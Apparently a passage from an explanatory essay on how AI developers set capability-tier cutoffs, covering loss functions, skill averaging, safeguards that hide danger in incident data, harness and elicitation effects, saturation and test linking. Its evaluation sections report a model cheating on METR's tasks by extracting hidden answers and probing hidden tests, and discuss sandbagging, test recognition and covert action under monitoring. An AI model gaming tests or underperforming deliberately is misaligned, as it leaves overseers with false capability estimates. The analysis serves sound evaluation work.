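The number of peaks doesn't matter when the task loss is squared and the computer learns the score using an all-threshold loss with a squared penalty. Yamasaki and Tanaka proved that this method can reach the lowest possible loss whatever the tier probabilities. A single number is enough because the best tier under the squared loss is the one closest to the average tier. For the model with the bottleneck, the average is 1.94, which again means tier 2. A method can thus be statistically optimal and still produce a bad recommendation for a developer if the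 loss doesn't match how bad each mistake really is.

### Scores that bunch together

The choice of surrogate can also make a learned score less informative. The sum of hinge penalties is a line made of straight pieces, and its lowest point is normally at a corner. With boundaries at 4 and 7, the corners are at 3, 5, 6 and 8, so fitting each case's score freely will produce only those four values.

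Suppose one AI model has a 95% chance of belonging in tier 1, 4% in tier 2 and 1% in tier 3, and another has chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. The hinge version of the all-threshold loss gives both a score of 3. If the developer later decides that under-classification is ten times as bad as over-classification, a model should be placed above a cutoff if it has at least a 9.1% chance of belonging there. The first model should be in tier 1 and the second in tier 3, but no cutoff can separate two models with the same score.

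Yamasaki and Tanaka show that the immediate-threshold version can do worse. When probabilities are widely spread, the two boundaries between three tiers can merge, leaving only two different scores, which is too few to separate the tiers. The harm in their simulations ranged from slight to serious. In one setting, the lowest possible error rate was 57.1%; the all-threshold method with the hinge penalty reached 57.5%, and a version with the penalty |1 − z| reached 65.7%. Learned scores also bunched when Yamasaki and Tanaka estimated people's ages from photographs, and the methods that produced them often predicted worse than methods with smooth losses.

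A developer can avoid the problem by using a smooth surrogate, such as the logistic one. The problem doesn't arise when the score comes directly from a test and the developer fits only the cutoffs.

### Two skills and one average

A score computed directly from test results can still combine the results badly. Suppose an attack requires at least 50 points on each of two skills, and two models score (60, 60) and (95, 25). Only the first can carry out the attack, but both average 60. Any cutoff on the average therefore puts them in the same tier, no matter how much labelled data is used to fit it. A cutoff set by policy has the same problem, since it would restrict both models at 55 and neither at 65.

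Weighting the skills differently does not solve this. A third model that scores (25, 95) could not carry out the attack either. Whatever the weights, the two harmless models' weighted scores average to the dangerous model's score, so at least one harmless model scores at least as high as the dangerous one.

Averaging can also create two peaks even when the individual test scores make clear which models can carry out the attack. Some models with an average of 60 can carry it out and others are harmless, and someone who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

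A separate pass mark of 50 for each skill sorts all three models correctly. This is the same as scoring each model by the weaker of its two results, as Irregular's procedure does for each route to an attack. A single score can therefore work, but only if it reflects how the skills combine.

Separate pass marks also have weaknesses. If a model's true level is 50 on both skills, right at the pass mark, and each test independently has an even chance of passing it, the model passes both only a quarter of the time. The developer may need to lower the marks to compensate. The rule also assumes that the model works alone. An attacker who already has the second skill could use the model that scores (95, 25), so the threat model has to cover the skills people can contribute.

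### When safeguards hide the danger

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct, but labels based on recorded harm can be wrong because of existing safeguards. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found this problem in hospital records. They analysed three intensive-care datasets that one hospital collected over three decades, and estimated how the risk of death varied with each measurement after adjusting for the other recorded factors.

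A healthy level of sodium in the blood is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. The risk of death rose as sodium increased above 145, as doctors would expect, but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment with water and electrolytes became more common at about the level where the risk began to fall.

Creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, showed a similar pattern. In the newest data, the risk was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and dropped sharply at higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. These patterns are consistent with the sickest patients receiving more treatment and benefiting from it, but they do not prove it, because the researchers did not control treatment decisions. Lengerich and colleagues write that establishing the cause will require prospective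 studies.

A program trained on these records would rate severe cases as safer than moderate ones. Lengerich and colleagues warn that it could divert treatment from the patients who need it most.

Incident records could also make the most capable AI models look safe, though this is an inference from the hospital data and no one has shown it for AI. Suppose seven models score 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and every model scoring 50 or more would cause a serious incident without strict safeguards. The developer applies these safeguards only to the three models above 65, and they work, so only the models at 50 and 60 cause incidents.

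An analyst now labels a model as high-tier if it has caused an incident, and looks for the single cutoff that misplaces the fewest models. The correct cutoff of 45 seems to misplace three, because the restricted models have clean records. A cutoff above 90 seems to misplace only two, so the analyst would conclude that no model needs strict safeguards. If each under-classification counts ten times as much as a false alarm, 45 becomes the better cutoff again, with a penalty of 3 against 20. But every further restricted model with a clean record adds another false alarm, and with 18 more of them the analyst would go back to the cutoff above 90.

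People who set cutoffs by policy can make the same mistake. If a company wants to raise its High cutoff because its High models have caused no trouble, it needs to show that the safeguards weren't the reason.

Unlike doctors, developers can study the untreated case by testing a model in an isolated system with its safeguards switched off. These tests show what the model can do, but not how many attackers would use it or how often they would succeed, so incident data remain useful.

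### Round numbers in hospitals

Lengerich and colleagues also found signs that cutoffs set by policy harm patients. Two common scoring systems for intensive care, APACHE II and SOFA, use a creatinine threshold of 3.5. APACHE II treats risk as rising steadily with creatinine, but in the newest data risk peaked at 3.5 and then fell. In older pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure was below 80. Risk also jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60 in early intensive-care data, and at age 80 in all three datasets. The body doesn't change abruptly on a birthday, so these jumps probably reflect how doctors treated patients.

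In their explanation, the best threshold is the reading at which a patient's risk is the same with and without treatment. If doctors start treating at that reading, the risk curve has no jump. If they start too late, patients just below the threshold miss treatment that would have helped, and risk drops suddenly at the threshold. Over the decades, the jumps at 50, 55 and 60 became smoother and the steep rise in risk linked to urea in the blood shrank, probably because treatment improved and doctors began to combine several measurements.

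This evidence of harm is only suggestive. The researchers acknowledge that some of the jumps may come from a shortage of patients at certain readings. Patients just below a threshold may also benefit less from treatment than those above it. A round threshold such as 3.5 is no more harmful than 3.7 if both are equally far from the best threshold. But people often choose round numbers because they are easy to remember, which is no reason to expect them to be in the right place.

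AI cutoffs use round numbers too, such as OpenAI's 80th percentile and the 10% success rate that Irregular uses as an example. In principle, developers could check them by looking for a sudden change in harm at the cutoff. The hospital researchers measured deaths, which already include deaths from treatment, but AI incident records mostly leave out the cost of safeguards. At the right cutoff, harm should therefore fall by as much as the safeguards cost. If they cost $20 million a year and harm falls by $80 million just above the cutoff, the cutoff is too high. A developer would need many models close to the cutoff to measure such a drop, and no developer has that many.

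### More flexible models

A developer that distrusts the assumptions behind a threshold method can use a model that makes fewer, such as multinomial logistic regression, which estimates a probability for each tier without assuming that the tiers have an order. Yamasaki and Tanaka compared a neural-network version of it with their threshold methods on artificial data, using 900 training cases. It did better than most of them on the shuffled tiers, but the threshold methods with smooth losses did as well or better when each case's tier probabilities had a single peak.

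This was true even when some cases had much more spread-out probabilities than others, which threshold methods cannot represent exactly. Yamasaki and Tanaka attribute this to the threshold methods' smaller estimation error, which outweighed their slightly larger approximation error. When data are limited, a simple model that is slightly wrong can predict better than a flexible one. An AI developer with twelve labelled AI models instead of 900 cases would usually do better with the simple statistical model, unless it had a strong reason to expect two peaks.

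Lengerich and colleagues used generalized additive models, which learn a separate curve for each measurement and add the results. Such a model could handle the attack that requires 50 points on both skills, because each curve would jump from 0 to 1 at 50 and only an AI system scoring at least 50 on both would reach a total of 2. People can also inspect the curves, which is how the researchers noticed the odd patterns in sodium and creatinine.

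Additive models can fail when there are two routes to an attack. Suppose skills A and B together are enough, and so are C and D, but A and C are not, and neither are B and D. The two dangerous pairs then have the same combined total as the two harmless pairs, so no cutoff can put both dangerous pairs above both harmless ones. A more flexible model could learn the pattern if it had enough cases (for scale, the hospital datasets had between 24,509 and 76,540 admissions each). An AI developer would do better to write the two routes into the rule, which requires knowing the routes but needs no labelled cases.

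### Adjusting for safeguards

Flexible statistical models don't correct labels that safeguards have distorted, but a sensitivity analysis can show how much the distortion matters. The developer changes an uncertain assumption and checks whether the cutoff moves. In the example with seven models, the developer doesn't know how many of the three restricted models would have caused an incident without safeguards. If none would have, the best cutoff is above 90. If only the model at 90 would have, cutoffs of 45 and 85 fit equally well. If the models at 80 and 90 would have, or all three, the best cutoff is 45. The developer therefore only needs to know whether the number is at least two, and tests with the safeguards switched off could help determine that.

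Causal adjustment estimates how many incidents would have happened without the safeguards. If a model caused one incident while its safeguards stopped 90% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the estimate is ten incidents. The estimate depends heavily on that percentage, falling to five at 80% and rising to twenty at 95%. If the model caused no incidents, the estimate is zero at any of these rates, although the true number without safeguards could be well above that.

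A better estimate would come from comparing models with similar scores but different safeguards. Hospitals can sometimes make this kind of comparison because doctors don't all follow thresholds strictly, so two patients with the same reading may receive different care. A developer that follows its framework restricts every model above the cutoff, so it has no unrestricted models with similar scores for comparison. It could release a few high-scoring models with weaker safeguards, but that would expose the public to the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent.

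## When the score does not measure the same thing each time

Comparing models with similar scores only makes sense if the scores come from similar test runs. The calculations so far took each model's score as given, but the same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the software around it and the rules for counting a success. A cutoff between those scores would put the model in two different tiers.

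Two results from 2026 show how large the differences can be. Neither comes from a dangerous-capability test, but those tests depend on the same kinds of software and scoring rules.

### One model, several scores

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also used intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests checked. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

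| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not published |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put the model far ahead of both. All three rules have problems. A model may cheat because it can't do a task or because cheating is quicker, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

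METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress, and judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

The other result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each task and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in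 the Provider Adapter.

Astra's score also depended on the reasoning setting, but more reasoning did not always raise it. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with the setting at "none", 17.5% at low, and 62.7% at the highest setting. In the Provider Adapter, it never scored below 96.7%. A cutoff of 80% would therefore not determine Astra's tier unless someone also specified the harness.

Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage did this. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

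### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through good prompts, tools, a suitable harness and enough time. If testers do this badly, the score is too low and the model may end up in too low a tier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its long conversations tripled its scores without any change to the model.

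Anthropic found a similar effect in February on a test it used to assess automated AI research, in which the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours. The same model therefore just missed the 8-hour mark with the standard tools but easily passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental set.

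The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends matching elicitation effort to what realistic attackers could manage. By that standard, testers can also rate a model too high by using a setup that no attacker could copy. Elicitation methods often improve quickly after a release, so a rating that was right at launch can be too low a few months later. The forum suggests leaving room for such improvements or giving each result an expiry date.

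Refusals also lower scores. A model that declines to answer a question about viruses gets no marks, but an attacker who bypasses the safety training may still get the answer. For several biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic therefore used scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

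### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which would also make its tier too low. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish how often this happened or how it affected the score. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score if the model uses that awareness to find loopholes.

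Anthropic has measured a related ability, acting covertly under monitoring. Mythos 5.1 was its first model to do better on these tests than Claude Mythos Preview. Its performance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on one test and no better on another. These results are evidence about whether a model could hide something, but they don't show that Mythos 5.1 held back on any capability test.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct than a poor harness because rerunning the test may produce the same low score. It also makes low scores less trustworthy than high ones, since a model can't easily fake an ability on a sound test. METR considers Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require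 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Leaked and faulty test items

A model's score will be too high if the test answers were in its training data. Two of Anthropic's biology tests use unpublished sequences, which gives the company high confidence that the results don't reflect leaked answers. Faulty tasks can lower a score if the grader rejects correct solutions, or raise it if the model uses a loophole. The gap between 11.3 and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much loopholes and forbidden shortcuts can affect a score.

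Another of Anthropic's biology evaluations tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that would not work. The company is not confident that differences in score reflect differences in real-world success, and it plans to retire the test.

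### Saturation

A test is saturated when the models taking it score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose a test has 40 equally difficult tasks, and two models solve each task with probabilities of 50% and 86%. On average they solve 20 and 34 tasks, a clear difference. On 40 much easier tasks, the same gap in log-odds gives success rates of 97% and 99.5%, or about 39 and 40 tasks. The gap in ability is the same, but luck could easily hide a difference of one task.

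Saturation is a particular problem for rule-out tests, which developers design so that failure shows a model lacks a capability. Passing doesn't show that the model has it. For example, an entry-level researcher must be able to do most of a set of small research tasks, but the job requires more than that. Once every new model passes, the test provides no evidence about which tier any of them belongs in.

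The effect on the tier depends on how a developer uses the result. If the developer treats the pass mark as a strict cutoff, every new model will go in the higher tier, including some that don't belong there. If the developer compares new models with old ones, two models at the ceiling will look equally capable, and the more dangerous one may be given the other's lower rating.

Tests in the same field can saturate at different times. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the blogger Simon Willison notes that on ExploitGym, another security test, Astra scored only 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Of the two tests, only ExploitGym can still show whether the next model is better than Astra at this kind of work. A harder test may also saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, and by September OpenAI was reporting that Astra had reached the test's ceiling.

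### What replaced Anthropic's rule-out tests

Early in 2026, Anthropic had a tier for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. One set of research tasks had a cutoff of 0.6, chosen so that any lower score would safely rule out that ability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. Opus 4.6 also passed most of the cutoffs in another set of research tests. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, just below the cutoff of 22.5.

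Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer rule out the tier, and relied mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Eleven thought it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely with better tools, and two thought it already possible. After contacting those five to clarify their answers, Anthropic reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

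METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds this weak evidence. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance", so even if all of them chose it, the risk could still be 40%. One of the five never directly answered the question. Contacting only the people whose answers implied a higher risk could also have biased the result towards a lower tier. METR recommends a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It agrees that the risk was very low, but bases this partly on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

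By September, Anthropic had stopped running these automated research tests. For Mythos 5.1, it relied most on its staff's experience using the model, and also looked for signs that AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. In a newer test called CoBench, a model gets old code, logs and internal messages, and must find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

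CoBench therefore gives Anthropic a new rule-out cutoff based on more realistic work. But elicitation may already be affecting the scores. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations on the same budget.

### Old cutoffs under new conditions

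A fitted cutoff depends on how the labelled cases were tested. Suppose the twelve models in the earlier example were tested with an old harness, and the developer then switches to one that adds 15 points to every score. A new model that would have scored 55 now scores 70, so the fitted cutoff of 66.5 puts it in tier 3 instead of tier 2. The developer would not see the problem in the error rate, which stays at 2/12 because nobody has retested the twelve models.

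The higher score may be right. If attackers can also use the new harness, the model is more dangerous than the old test suggested. The same is then true of the twelve older models, so experts need to recheck those models' labels.

With a policy-set cutoff, the number or name can stay the same while its meaning changes. In February, a score above 0.80 on Anthropic's long virology tasks counted towards requiring ASL-3 protections. In September, the company described the same score as a sign of "notable" capability. The DNA screening test kept its "high concern" label, but the definition changed. In February, a model earned that label by evading every screening method for at least one of the ten targets. By September, a model had to meet all the criteria for all ten targets on every method.

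The number and the conditions can also change together. In another Anthropic trial, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol with a model's help, and graders counted the critical failures out of 18. Fewer failures meant a more capable model. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but lowered the mark to 1.8 after consulting experts. The time allowed changed as well:

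| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

Groups with more time made fewer critical failures, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the models. All three results were above both marks, so lowering the mark did not change any outcomes.

A capability threshold written in words doesn't depend on any one test. METR could still judge GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's description of Critical after its own measurement had failed. But experts have to judge what the results of each new test mean, and they may disagree. Companies can also revise the wording, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

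### Specifying the procedure

A cutoff should specify the test version, the harness, the reasoning effort, the rules for handling refusals and cheating, and whether the best attempt or the average counts. Anthropic ran each of its automated research tests on Opus 4.6 thirty times and usually reported the best result. On one version of a forecasting task, the model passed the cutoff in only one trial, so its average would probably have fallen short.

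Even a small software update can change which side of a cutoff a model falls on. Anthropic recently changed the software for a multiple-choice virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. A cutoff of 0.57 would have put a different model in the higher tier each time. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and both models scored far above the mark it actually uses, which is the human expert average of 0.221.

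A fixed procedure keeps scores comparable, but it becomes less realistic as attackers get better tools. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses. It uses the Standard one to compare models and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its own company's features. A developer could also keep one fixed procedure for tracking progress and use the strongest realistic one to assign tiers, but it would need a separate cutoff for each procedure.

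### Linking an old test to a new one

When a developer replaces a saturated test, it can carry the cutoff over by including some of the old tasks in the new test. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, puts models and tasks on the same scale. In its simplest version, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

$$P(\text{solve}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

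where σ is the same function as in ordinal logistic regression. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

Suppose the old test has five tasks with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the cutoff is an ability of 2. A model at the cutoff solves 81% of the tasks on average. The developer keeps the two hardest tasks, adds three harder ones and estimates all the difficulties again from new results. If it sets the average difficulty to zero each time, the new test's tasks may also come out at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The two shared tasks had difficulties of 1 and 2 on the old scale and now have −2 and −1, so every value on the new scale is 3 lower. The cutoff becomes

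$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 2 - 3 = -1$$

A model with this ability solves the five new tasks with probabilities of about 73%, 50%, 27%, 12% and 5%, or 33% on average. A cutoff of 81% on the old test therefore corresponds to 33% on the new one. A developer that kept the cutoff at 81% would have unintentionally made the higher tier much harder to reach.

The method depends on the shared tasks staying equally hard. If the answers have leaked, the tasks will look easier than they are, the new cutoff will be too low, and some models will end up in too high a tier. The developer also has to link the tests before the old one saturates completely, because a task that every model solves gives no information about how hard it is. Linking also only carries over the old cutoff, so if that was wrong, the new one will be too.

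Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic fixes Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and recalculates the index when it adds models, so earlier scores shift slightly. In September, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 of 158.2 to 169.0. A cutoff of 160 would separate Mythos 5 from the other two, although the index isn't precise enough to distinguish the three reliably. Anthropic uses the index to track the pace of progress, not as a cutoff. A developer that did use it as a cutoff would need to recalculate the cutoff with each update, for instance by defining it as a particular older model's current score.

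### Reporting the tier under several rules

When experts disagree about how to score a test, a developer can calculate the tier under each reasonable rule. With a cutoff of 8 hours, all three of METR's estimates would put GPT-5.6 Sol in the higher tier, so how cheating is scored would not change the tier, although the interval under the usual rule extends down to 5 hours. With a cutoff of 40 hours, only the usual rule would put the model in the lower tier.

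In that case the developer could apply the stricter safeguards while it closes the loopholes and reruns the affected tasks. If the model then solved the long tasks without exploiting loopholes, the higher tier would be right. If it failed them despite good elicitation and showed no sign of holding back, the developer would have good reason to use the lower tier.
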